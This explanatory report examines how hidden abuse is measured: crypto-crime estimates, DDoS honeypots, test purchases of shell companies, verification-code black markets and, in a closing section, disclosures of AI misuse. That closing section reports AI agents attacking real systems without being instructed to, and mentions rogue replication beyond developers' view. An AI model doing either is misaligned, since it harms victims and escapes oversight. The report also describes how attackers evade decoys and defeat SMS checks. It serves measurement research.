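The revisions can reverse a trend. Chainalysis's first figure for 2024 was lower than its revised figure for 2023, so crime appeared to have fallen. The company warned at the time that 2024 would probably be a record year, and the revised 2024 figure is higher. TRM describes a decline from $85.9 billion in 2021 to $64.5 billion in 2024. Late discovery could produce some or all of that decline even if crime had stayed level.

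Both companies then reported a large increase for 2025. Chainalysis counted at least $154 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026), and TRM counted $158 billion. Much of the increase came from changes in what counts as illicit. TRM attributes most of the growth in sanctions-related flows to new sanctions on large organisations and better identification of addresses belonging to organisations already under sanctions. One rouble-linked currency, A7A5, accounted for $72 billion, and TRM acknowledges that not all of this was sanctions evasion. When a government sanctions a payment network, the network's transfers can enter the illicit total even if they were already widely known.

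The companies also have a commercial interest in these numbers because they sell tools for tracing illicit funds. TRM attributes part of the 2025 increase to its improved tracing, including Beacon Network, its system for sharing intelligence with police and exchanges. That may well be true, but the claim also promotes TRM's services. Transparency International U.S. (2026) advises readers to treat such private estimates as "directional rather than definitive".

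Chainalysis now forecasts how much its estimates will grow as it identifies more wallets. It found at least $14 billion in payments to scammers in 2025 and expects that total to reach $17 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* (2026). By that forecast, it had already found about 82% of the money. But the forecast covers only wallets that Chainalysis expects to identify, so neither it nor any later revision will include payments to wallets that nobody ever links to a scam.

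## What can honeypots and test purchases measure?

Police seize few criminal databases, and rivals leak only some of the others. Researchers can produce evidence without waiting for a seizure or leak. They can set up a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts and records attacks. They can also make test purchases, applying for a service to see how often a control stops them.

### How a decoy records an attack

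Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic from many computers until it stops working. In one common type, the attacker sends a small request to someone else's public server, such as one that computers use to set their clocks, and forges the return address so that the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. Attackers find these servers by scanning the internet and keep lists of the ones that respond. A decoy server that responds to the scans ends up on some of these lists, and when an attacker uses one of those lists, the decoy receives requests that carry the victim's address.

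The decoy's log gives the victim's address and the attack's start time and length. It records the attack even if the victim never notices or reports it, or if the attack fails because, for example, a protection company filters out the traffic. The log can't identify the attacker because the return address is false.

*1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks* (Thomas, Clayton and Beresford) describes a network that usually had about 65 decoys and recorded 5.18 million attacks from July 2014 onwards. Each decoy answers a few requests, then stops replying and alerts the others, so it absorbs part of the attack instead of adding to it.

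Researchers have to decide what counts as an attack, since people who are only scanning also send requests. Thomas and his co-authors counted an attack only when one decoy received more than five packets with no gap longer than 15 minutes. This rule wrongly labelled about 229 events a day as attacks, or 3% of the total. They recognised these errors because the requests went to services that the decoys had never offered.

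In *SoK*, Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues (2023) applied several honeypot networks' rules for counting attacks to the same three months of data. The totals ranged from 4.4 million to 30.3 million attacks, largely because some rules count an attack again for every honeypot it uses. The number of victims differed by only 15% between two of the best-known sets of rules, so victim counts are easier to compare across studies.

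### What share of attacks do decoys see?

Thomas and colleagues used capture-recapture, comparing the logs of two groups of decoys, to estimate what share of attacks their decoys recorded. The estimated average was between 85.1% and 96.6%, depending on the protocol (the type of service the attacker abuses).

These averages leave out days when the overlap was too small to give an estimate. For DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, the average covers 727 of roughly 1,000 days. The researchers think that on many of the missing days, the decoys saw few of the attacks. If so, the average has survivorship bias, because it omits the days with the worst coverage.

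Leaked logs from DDoS-for-hire services, often called booters, list the attacks that customers ordered, so the researchers could check directly how many of those attacks the decoys had recorded.

| Protocol | Estimated coverage | Share of a large booter's attacks seen | Share of a smaller booter's attacks seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTP (tells computers the time) | 97% | 91% | 14% |
| SSDP (helps home devices find each other) | 91% | 27% | 2% |
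| DNS (looks up internet addresses) | 85% | 2% | 1% |

Across these three protocols combined, the decoys recorded about 16% of the large booter's attacks and 8% of the smaller one's. The logs cover shorter periods than the estimates, but this difference is unlikely to explain a drop from 85% to 2%.

The estimate failed because some attacks had no chance of reaching any decoy. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, 600 of them by attackers who never use decoys. Two groups of decoys each record 90% of the other 400, so each list has 360 attacks and 324 are on both. The formula gives 360 × 360 / 324, or 400 attacks in total. The researchers have seen 396 attacks, so they would conclude that they had missed 1% when they had missed about 60%.

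Thomas and colleagues suggest that some attackers recognise the decoys, while others have more servers than they need. When skilled attackers avoid decoys, they bring back the detection bias that honeypots were supposed to remove. An attacker who checks a list of servers for decoys before using it won't appear in any of the honeypot logs. Adding more decoys of the same kind doesn't help much, because a careful attacker will probably recognise those too.

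Nawrocki and colleagues compared honeypot data with alerts from a large DDoS protection company between November 2021 and January 2022, using only protocols that the honeypots supported. Even sizeable honeypot networks saw at most 11% of the company's attacks. Looser rules for what counts as an attack barely helped, because in most cases the attackers had never contacted a honeypot. These results undercut an assumption researchers had often made, that few attacks are left to find once additional honeypots detect hardly any new ones.

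The 11% figure may understate coverage of ordinary attacks. It comes from the customers of one protection company, who probably face more serious attackers than the online gamers who make up many of the booters' victims. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with a claim of near-complete coverage.

### Comparing seven observatories

*The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) compared ten data sets covering 2019 to mid-2023 from seven observatories, four academic and three in industry.

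| Observatory | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two honeypot networks, with about 30 and 65 active decoys | Attacks that bounce off other people's servers | Attacks that avoid the decoys, and attacks sent straight to the victim |
| Two network telescopes, with about 500,000 and 12 million mostly unused addresses | Victims' replies to traffic with random false return addresses | Attacks that bounce off servers or use real return addresses |
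| Two protection companies and an internet exchange | Attack traffic on its way to their customers | Attacks on everybody else, and some that are too small to trigger an alert |

The researchers counted a target as one address attacked on one day. The four academic observatories recorded 28.5 million targets, and only 0.55% of these appeared in all four data sets. Some of this low overlap is expected, because honeypots and telescopes detect different kinds of attack. Comparing the two honeypot networks is fairer because both look for the same kind. A little over half of each network's targets also appeared in the other's data.

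If the two networks were independent, this overlap would mean each detected a little over half of all such attacks. The comparison with industry suggests the real share is lower. Netscout, one of the protection companies, checked a sample of its own targets against the academic data. The best academic observatory had recorded 15% of those targets, and all four together had recorded 23%. Netscout's sample includes attacks that honeypots can't detect, which explains part of the gap.

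Netscout's data had large gaps too. Its sample contained only 2% to 6% of the targets each academic observatory had recorded. The sample covered about 28% of the company's alerts and left out minor attacks, so many of the missing targets may have been too small to matter to its customers, though even a ten-minute outage could matter to a home user.

The observatories agreed somewhat better on trends. Five had enough data to show a long-term trend in attacks bounced off servers, and all five recorded a rise in 2020 and a fall in 2021. For attacks sent straight to the victim, four out of five recorded growth over the whole period. The fifth, the protection company Akamai, recorded a slight decline. Its customers must control a whole block of internet addresses, which excludes most small organisations, so the decline could be real for those customers but is weak evidence about everybody else.

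Hiesgen and colleagues also reviewed 24 industry reports on DDoS attacks. None clearly explained how the company identified an attack, and some companies selected numbers that made the threat seem to be growing. Companies use these reports to promote DDoS protection, so they have little incentive to report a decline.

### Did the booter takedowns reduce attacks?

An incomplete record can still help measure a sudden change if its coverage stays about the same. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of action against booters. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 booters, and in May 2023 police seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters.

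The researchers modelled weekly attack counts in four data sources, allowing for trends and seasons. In such a model, a takedown with coefficient b multiplies the expected number of attacks by eᵇ. For the Cambridge honeypots, b was −0.4991, which gives a multiplier of 0.61, or a fall of 39%. The percentages below are new calculations from the published coefficients.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Estimated fall, with 95% range | Estimated change at Christmas 2021, with no takedown |
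|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% (3% to 62%) | 37% fall |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% (13% to 63%) | No significant change |
| Netscout, attack type common among booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% (4% to 26%) | 18% fall |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million to 45 million | 13% (5% to 20%) | No significant change |

All four sources show a statistically significant fall after the first wave, and the fall lasted about six weeks at most. None shows a significant effect from the second wave.

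The Christmas column makes the first result less convincing. The takedown came eleven days before Christmas, and two of the four sources show a fall of about the same size a year earlier, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal declines are common and treat their estimate as an upper bound on the takedown's effect. Hiesgen and colleagues saw small dips in their data after the first wave but no lasting effect on trends. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also found only a temporary reduction after the FBI took down 15 booter websites in December 2018.

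Booters claimed about 55 million attacks a week before the first wave, roughly 700 times the AmpPot figure and 1,200 times the Cambridge figure. Booters have a reason to exaggerate and may count attacks differently, but the honeypots clearly miss some attacks too. The takedown study is therefore much better evidence of the direction of the change than of the number of attacks.

After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters came back, with a median delay of 19 hours. If the 23 that never returned were included, the median would fall between the delays of the two slowest booters to come back. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, but nine of them had already survived the first, so the police were mostly seizing sites whose operators had shown that they would persist.

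A web domain is a chokepoint that many booter operators could replace within a day, but visits to the replacement sites were 80% to 90% below the earlier traffic to the seized ones. Attack volumes recovered anyway, and Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters attracted customers or that attackers changed their methods.

### Attacks on bait are not attempts at a check

Most attackers recorded in a honeypot log already had a machine, often rented, that could send traffic with a false source address. Those who rented had already passed any check the host made. The log omits applications that hosts rejected and payments that banks declined, so it can't be used to calculate a host's pass rate.

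An increase in attacks doesn't show that more people are passing the check either. If attacks double, hosts may have accepted twice as many abusive customers, or the same customers may have attacked twice as often. Vu and colleagues found an example of the second possibility in requests to the seized booter sites, where a six-week surge of about 500 automated requests a day came mainly from one customer's account key. Decoys that researchers set up to catch AI agents have the same limitation, since the number of agents that take the bait doesn't show how many could rent a server.

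### Test purchases supply the denominator

Researchers who make the attempts themselves know how many they made, so they can calculate a pass rate without estimating how much abuse went unnoticed. They can also vary one detail at random, such as the customer's apparent risk, and see whether it changes the result.

The largest tests of this kind concern shell companies, which have no real business and can hide who owns money or property. International standards require firms that sell them to collect identity documents from customers. Governments bound by the standards have promised since 2003 to ensure timely access to ownership information, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). If a seller doesn't collect identity documents, a criminal can use the company's name to open other accounts.

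For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 sellers in 182 countries to test whether they followed the rule. For *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) asked firms in 176 countries for anonymous companies and found a substantial number willing to break the standards. Firms in the mostly rich OECD countries complied significantly less often than firms in developing countries or tax havens.

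That ranking shows what a test can add to case records. Tax havens have a reputation for secrecy, which gives investigators and journalists a reason to look there. The researchers approached firms in all three groups, so their comparison didn't depend on where scandals had already come to light.

Even when the number of emails is known, the pass rate depends on how researchers treat sellers that don't reply and what they count as a pass. Suppose researchers email 100 sellers. Fifty never reply, 30 ask for proper documents and 20 offer a company without them. The pass rate is 20% of all emails but 40% of replies. A seller that didn't reply may have been suspicious, or the email may have gone to its spam folder. A seller that makes an offer by email may also still ask for documents before completing the sale, so even 20% may be too high.

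Persistence matters here too, because a criminal could still choose among 37 sellers even if only 1% of 3,700 ignored the rule. Criminals may find those sellers faster than a researcher who writes to everyone, because they can ask each other for recommendations.

The researchers ran the shell-company test in 2011–12 and again in 2020–21, sending over 12,000 requests in total (Findley, Haberly and colleagues, 2022). Because both rounds used the same kind of request, a change in the pass rate is easier to interpret than a change in arrests, which depends on how hard the police were looking.

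### Would a bank open the account?

For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) then asked all the world's internationally connected banks to open corporate accounts for shell companies they had set up themselves. They had incorporated a dozen, according to the catalogue entry for the study's replication data. Some of the companies suggested a high risk of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocuous.

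ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reported that thousands of banks and other intermediaries continued to accept customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime. This doesn't by itself prove that the banks broke the rules. Under the "risk-based approach" that the rules require, a bank should examine a riskier customer more closely but can then accept them. The difference between how banks treated risky and innocuous companies is more useful, because a bank that asked both for the same documents wasn't responding to the risk.

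The bank test covered thousands of banks but used only a dozen companies. That many banks is enough to estimate an average response accurately. But if one of the companies had an odd name or came from a country that banks distrust, that could affect hundreds of the responses.

### How much bought engagement do platforms remove?

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, tests social media platforms by buying fake likes, comments and other engagement and then checking how much the platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the centre's 2025 test.

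The centre bought over 100,000 units of engagement on seven platforms between September and November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered it, and the purchase cost about €252. VKontakte, a Russian platform, removed 96% of the fake accounts the researchers identified, the highest rate of the seven. On most platforms, most of the accounts and engagement were still active four weeks after the purchase.

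In an earlier test, the centre also reported a sample of fake accounts to the platforms. More than 95% were still active three weeks later, according to NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*. The centre had told the platforms which accounts to check, so detection wasn't the obstacle. The two results don't form a trend, because this one covers only accounts the researchers reported, while the other covers all the accounts they identified.

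Sellers can only use accounts that have passed the sign-up check and survived until the sale, so neither figure measures how often new accounts pass that check. Suppose a platform removes 90 out of 100 fake accounts within an hour of sign-up. A seller uses the other ten, and the platform removes two of these over the next four weeks. The test would show a removal rate of 20%, although the platform had removed 92% of the fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* describes a way to study the sign-up check more directly, by tracking the price of getting past it.

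The test works well for the narrower question of how long fake engagement lasts once someone buys it. On most of these platforms, a buyer can expect the majority of it to last at least four weeks. That is long enough for someone who needs likes for a weekend, regardless of how many other accounts the platform stopped.

### Researchers are not criminals

Researchers work under limits that criminals ignore. The companies they approach haven't agreed to take part, and some spend staff time on a fake customer. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013) note in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* that the shell-company researchers had clearance from a university ethics board. Buying from an illegal business also funds it, which is a reason to keep purchases small. When Kopp and colleagues ordered attacks from booters to compare them, they directed the attacks at their own network so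 that nobody else would be the victim.

These limits can bias the pass rate in either direction. A researcher who won't use stolen identity documents may fail a check that an experienced fraudster would pass. But a researcher may also have a clean payment record and a computer that no company has linked to abuse, so a check that relies on past behaviour could let the researcher through and stop the fraudster. A study can measure how one type of applicant fares, but applying the result to criminals requires an argument that they resemble that applicant.

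Tests also usually end before the abuse would begin. A bank that opens an account for a suspicious company might close it after the first strange transfer, and researchers who never make such a transfer can't measure how quickly that happens.

None of these audits tested whether a hosting company would rent a server to someone it should refuse. A host could commission such a test of its own sign-up check. This would avoid deceiving a company that hadn't consented, and might let the testers go further. But hosts that volunteered would probably be those that already took their checks seriously.

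## What do black-market prices reveal about evasion?

Some sellers pass sign-up checks on other people's behalf, and many publish their prices. They should charge more for checks that are harder to pass. Because the price approximates the cost per success, outsiders can learn something about a control without counting failed attempts.

A seller who charges less than the cost of a success, including failed attempts, can't do so for long without losing money, so a price of ten cents suggests that each success costs the seller at most ten cents. The price doesn't reveal the pass rate, because one-cent attempts that pass 10% of the time and nine-cent attempts that pass 90% of the time both cost ten cents per success.

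A black-market price can show that someone offers a service and roughly what it costs the buyer, but not how many attempts fail or how long the result lasts. A high price can also make a check look harder to pass than it is, because sellers may charge far more than they spend if few people know how to pass it.

### The price of a text-message code

Most online platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, to confirm that a person with a working phone is behind it. Sellers defeat this check with SIM farms, banks of SIM cards that can receive codes for thousands of numbers. The buyer signs up with one of the seller's numbers, and the seller passes on the code.

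*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these codes for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025. The last column is a new calculation.

| Country of the phone number | Average price of a code | Codes for $100 |
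|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 20 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 30 |
| United States | $0.26 | 384 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | 1,250 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. If they are right, the price gap between Japan and Britain mostly reflects how much harder it is to get a SIM card in Japan, and is weak evidence of how carefully the platforms check new accounts.

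A high price in one country may not matter to a buyer who can use a number from another. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, pointed out that a fake Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. Such a buyer can choose the cheapest number Facebook accepts from any country, and has reason to pay more for a Japanese one only if the account has to look Japanese.

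Platforms are also hard to compare because a seller can use one SIM card for hundreds of them. Anton Dek, the other co-lead, said that sellers recover the cost of the card from popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from many less popular ones. A code for an obscure platform can therefore be very cheap, however good that platform's check is.

The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's methodology lists cloud companies, online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges among the platforms covered. Code prices for cloud companies are more relevant to server rental than those for social networks, but a cloud company may also require a bank card or an identity document to open an account, and the price of the code covers neither.

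The index has its own selection problem. The researchers found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten, four of which supply the prices at any one time. They chose sellers whose prices and stock anyone could download, preferably without logging in, and left out the second largest partly because it was more expensive and required a login. A seller who deals only with trusted customers would never appear in the index. Dek said state-backed groups are hard to see in this market because they often use their own closed infrastructure.

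### What does a usable account cost?

Buying a verification code doesn't always get the buyer a working account. The Cambridge researchers bought codes and tried to use them to verify fake American Facebook accounts. Codes from one large provider worked only 21% of the time, while those from another worked over 90% of the time.

Dek attributed much of the difference to the type of number. Some sellers use virtual numbers, which companies buy in bulk. These are usually cheap, but they often carry data that identifies the company behind them, and many platforms block them. A number from an ordinary SIM card is much harder to tell apart from a real customer's.

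If the seller charges for failures, the cost of a usable account is the price of a code divided by the success rate. At ten cents per code, an account costs 48 cents with a 21% success rate and 11 cents with a 90% rate. The provider with the 21% rate would have to charge just over two cents per code to match the other's cost per account. A buyer who compares only list prices could therefore choose the provider that costs more per account.

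A failed registration can cost the buyer more than the price of the code. Dek said that some platforms ban a user's internet address after a failure, so the buyer may need a new one. If each failure costs another 20 cents (an invented figure), the gap between the two providers becomes much larger.

| Assumption | Cost per account at 21% success | Cost per account at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-cent code, failures charged | 48 cents | 11 cents |
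| 26-cent code (the US average), failures charged | $1.24 | 29 cents |
| Ten-cent code, failures charged, and 20 cents more for each failure | $1.23 | 13 cents |

If the seller refunds failures, the first row is ten cents in both columns, but the buyer still loses time. The success rates are also less certain than the prices. Roozenbeek told The Jerusalem Post that with at least one service, "we succeeded every time we tried", but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of tries. Ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of 75%, since a provider with that rate would succeed ten times in a row about one time in 18.

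A successful registration doesn't show how long the account will last. A platform can close it the next day because of how it behaves, and WhatsApp told the newspaper that it screens users with technical and behavioural signals as well as phone numbers. If the platform closes half of the new accounts before the buyer can use them, every figure in the table doubles.

### Why did prices rise before elections?

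A price can rise because a control has become harder to pass or because more people want to buy. The Cambridge researchers looked at code prices for eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

They think the likely cause is demand from people who run influence campaigns. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to a visible phone number, which reveals the country, so a campaign aimed at Kenyan voters, say, would need Kenyan numbers. On Facebook it could use accounts from anywhere.

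Because the price of codes for Facebook did not rise, a shortage of local SIM cards before elections looks like a weak explanation. The same cards serve every platform, so if phone companies had made them harder to get, codes for all platforms should have become more expensive. Stricter checks by Telegram and WhatsApp alone would fit the prices as well as extra demand does, although both companies would have had to tighten their checks repeatedly before elections in many countries.

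Price levels are similarly ambiguous. Codes for WhatsApp cost $1.02 on average worldwide, compared with $0.10 for X. Roozenbeek suggested that stricter vetting could explain the high prices for messaging apps, but the need for local numbers could also explain some of the difference. Some of the demand also comes from people who aren't criminals or propagandists. One seller told The Jerusalem Post that its customers included software testers, marketers and people worried about their privacy.

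Data on stock and sales can help separate supply from demand. Stock at the end of a week equals stock at the start, plus new numbers, minus sales. In the next table, an imaginary seller begins each week with 10,000 numbers and raises the price in both unusual weeks.

| | Numbers added | Numbers sold | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| More buyers | 5,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
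| SIM cards harder to get | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |

Sales can show which explanation is right because they rise when demand grows and fall when supply shrinks, whereas the price and the stock each change in the same direction in both unusual weeks.

The Cambridge index records stock but not sales. An analyst could try to infer sales from drops in stock, but would miss sales if the seller restocked between two daily readings. Stock figures are also somewhat inflated, because one SIM card can appear in the listings for hundreds of platforms and a reseller may list another seller's numbers. The index's methodology marks four of the top ten sellers as suspected of reselling, using virtual numbers, or both.

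Even with sales data, a stricter check by the platform could be mistaken for a surge in demand for accounts. Suppose buyers want 4,500 accounts a week and a new filter cuts the success rate per code from 90% to 45%. They now need 10,000 codes instead of 5,000, so sales double and stock falls, just as they would if buyers wanted twice as many accounts.

The price of a code could fall when a check improves, because a code that rarely works is worth less. If the price drops from ten cents to six while the success rate drops from 90% to 20%, the cost of an account rises from 11 cents to 30. Repeating the verification test at regular intervals would reveal this increase, which a price list would not show.

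A very effective control can also leave no price to record. Russia banned third-party account registrations, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended codes for Russian numbers, according to the University of Cambridge. A worldwide average would then exclude Russia. Because Russian codes had been among the cheapest, the average would rise slightly, but this would greatly understate how hard it had become to buy one.

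### Do advertised prices mean anything?

Herley and Florêncio, the two Microsoft researchers who criticised surveys of cybercrime losses, argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* that outsiders can learn very little from prices in a market full of cheats. They were writing about open chat channels where strangers offered stolen card numbers and bank logins, often for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. In one case they cite, someone valued 40,000 accounts holding $10 million at less than $500.

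They thought the goods were cheap because many were worthless. Cheats, known in these markets as rippers, take the money and deliver nothing, or sell the same card to several people. Buyers can't tell rippers from honest sellers in advance, so they offer only what an average card is worth. Honest sellers get less than their goods are worth and tend to leave, which lowers the average value further. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars with hidden faults.

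Herley and Florêncio illustrated the possible scale with a card number on sale for $3.50. They assumed that a stolen card could yield $350 in fraud but that banks stop 90% of it, which leaves an expected $35. They also assumed that buyers want to double their money, so each purchase must return $7 on average. If q is the share of cards that come from rippers, then

$35 × (1 − q) = $7

and q is 80%. A working card would really cost $17.50, because the buyer has to pay for five to get one. The calculation has the same form as the one for text-message codes, with honest sellers' share of the cards in place of the success rate.

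The 80% figure comes from the assumptions, not from a count of rippers. If banks stop 98% of fraud instead of 90%, a stolen card is worth $7 and the same $3.50 price implies no rippers. A low price could mean that stealing cards is easy, that using them is hard, or that most sellers are lying.

One study that Herley and Florêncio reviewed found some direct evidence of bad goods, as 22% of the card numbers posted on a channel failed a simple arithmetic check that random digits pass one time in ten. But none of the studies they reviewed documented a completed sale of illicit goods. They warned that averaging asking prices gives too much weight to sellers who ask a lot and sell little.

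The Cambridge index weights prices by stock, which reduces that problem but lets codes that nobody buys pull the average toward their price. If one seller lists a million unwanted codes at five cents each, and another sells out of 10,000 codes at a dollar each every day, the weighted average is about six cents. Weighting by sales would better reflect what buyers pay.

Records of completed sales at MaxiDed, the bulletproof host, support part of the objection, since most of its packages that permitted abuse never sold. But its merchants seem to have filled nearly every order, so its markups are hard to dismiss as a trick to attract victims. Unlike an anonymous seller in a chat channel, MaxiDed was an established shop that wanted repeat customers, so we can't infer from its records how common cheating was elsewhere.

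Spam revenue gives a less direct test. Researchers who infiltrated a botnet found that a campaign of 350 million emails earned $2,731.88, according to Herley and Florêncio. Sending them at a commonly quoted price of $80 per million would have cost $28,000, so nobody paying that price could have profited from this campaign. The researchers found signs that the botnet's operators had sent the spam for themselves, in which case no customer paid the quoted price.

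Sellers of text-message codes have less room to cheat than sellers of stolen cards, because a buyer can quickly test one code for a few cents before ordering a thousand. The Cambridge test also used actual purchases, so the evidence on those providers covers delivery as well as advertising. Even so, one of the largest providers sold codes that worked only 21% of the time. Its customers may have wanted codes for other platforms, or may not have known that a competitor was better.

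Some criminal markets also try to keep cheats out. In *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) compared 23 criminal forums, whose known memberships ranged from about 7,000 to 5.3 million. They searched the forums for 836 aliases of people charged with cybercrime, and classed a forum as successful if they could link it to the sales behind a case. Forums were more likely to be successful if they verified sellers and if their administrators stayed neutral in trades.

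Prices on such forums probably deserve more trust than prices on a channel that anyone can join. But the evidence for this comes from criminal charges, so it has the detection bias that prices were supposed to avoid. A forum could appear unsuccessful because its sellers stayed anonymous. Campobasso and colleagues accept that finding no charged seller on a forum doesn't prove that real trade is impossible there.

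### Britain's ban on SIM farms

A new British law will offer a good test of the index. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates offences of possessing and supplying SIM farms. It became law on 29 April 2026, not in April 2025 as the University of Cambridge's announcement states. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), published in July, gives police and the public guidance on the offences and on legitimate uses of devices that hold several SIM cards.

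The fraud minister, Lord Hanson, said on 3 November 2026 that the ban was "now in force". *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) describes a SIM farm as a device that can use five or more SIM cards at once or interchangeably to send texts or make calls in large numbers.

The first results announced alongside the ban were eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details, after VodafoneThree, a mobile operator, shared intelligence with police about suspected SIM farms. Baldock (2026), in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*, quotes a National Crime Agency official saying the farms let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts". The operation shows that a phone company can help police find some SIM farms, but the ban can't be credited with the arrests because it was only just taking effect. The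 arrests also don't show how many farms remained or whether codes had become harder to buy.

If the ban works, British codes should become more expensive compared with codes from similar countries that changed nothing. That comparison would exclude the effect of price changes across the whole market, such as those caused by a surge in demand for accounts on one platform. Sellers may have adjusted before the law took effect, so the comparison should start well before November, and preferably before April.

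Sellers could also respond by moving their equipment abroad. TechRadar's *SIM-Farm-as-a-Service* reports that the security company Infrawatch found 94 SIM farms in 17 countries, all linked by shared software. It says the farms offered connections to 35 mobile networks, including the main British ones. Infrawatch's chief executive said Britain was the only country to have outlawed SIM farms, which makes it hard for police to act across borders. If sellers can use British SIM cards from abroad, the price may hardly change.

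But a stable price wouldn't prove that the ban had failed. Sellers might replace British SIM cards with virtual numbers and keep charging ten cents. If the success rate then fell from 90% to 21%, an account would cost more than four times as much at the same published price. To detect that, the researchers would have to repeat their verification test with British numbers as well as track the price.

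## What do records of AI agents' own misconduct show and miss?

The evidence discussed so far concerns human criminals. In 2026, AI companies and outside testers also disclosed cases in which AI agents attacked real systems without being instructed to, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept publishing reports on people who misuse AI models. These records are about AI, but they too include only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

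### What can a laboratory see?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can inspect what customers ask it to do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Once investigators understand a case, they ban the accounts involved.

When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer receives no requests and has no accounts to ban. Misuse comes to light only if a victim, a hosting company or an incident response firm notices the attack and can tell that an AI was involved. If laboratories get better at banning people, some will probably switch to downloaded models, and recorded misuse would then fall even if actual misuse didn't. Developers' records also miss rogue replication, because an agent running a copied model on its own server sends the developer no requests.

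Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that the cases aren't typical of misuse because it picked the most notable and novel ones, much as security vendors do. In one case, a suspected Russian espionage group built AI workflows that registered web domains and set up hosting for phishing emails, and a person stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. This is decent evidence that AI can do the clerical work of acquiring infrastructure. But a state-backed group can supply money and identities, so the case is weak evidence about an agent that has neither.

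*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough information about what those customers did.

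Guru and her co-authors accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, though they also saw more customers asking for help inside networks that those customers had already broken into. Detection could in principle explain all of the rise. With no change in the true mix of customers, the recorded share would still have risen this much if Anthropic had become about 2.6 times as likely to catch and document a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one.

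OpenAI sees only part of many operations. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. In October 2026 the company announced it had banned Russian and Iranian accounts involved in influence campaigns. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

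Those reports are a doubtful source. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI couldn't corroborate all the claims in them, and the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts were involved.

Google has a wider view because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins at other companies. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Mandiant's cases, use of Google's Gemini models and the group's own research. It describes attack code that the group believes an attacker wrote with an AI model other than Gemini. The evidence was the code's style, which included textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. An attacker could have removed most of that evidence by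 editing the code, and style alone rarely identifies the model.

Google's findings also show how quickly a report that something hasn't been observed can go out of date. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, in early September, Google had not yet observed criminals using fully autonomous attack pipelines against real targets. About ten weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its November edition *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that this edition describes a tool that found and exploited weaknesses with no human in the loop, and that Google associated the tool with activity against French websites. Such tools may have spread during those weeks, or Google may only then have found one already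 in use.

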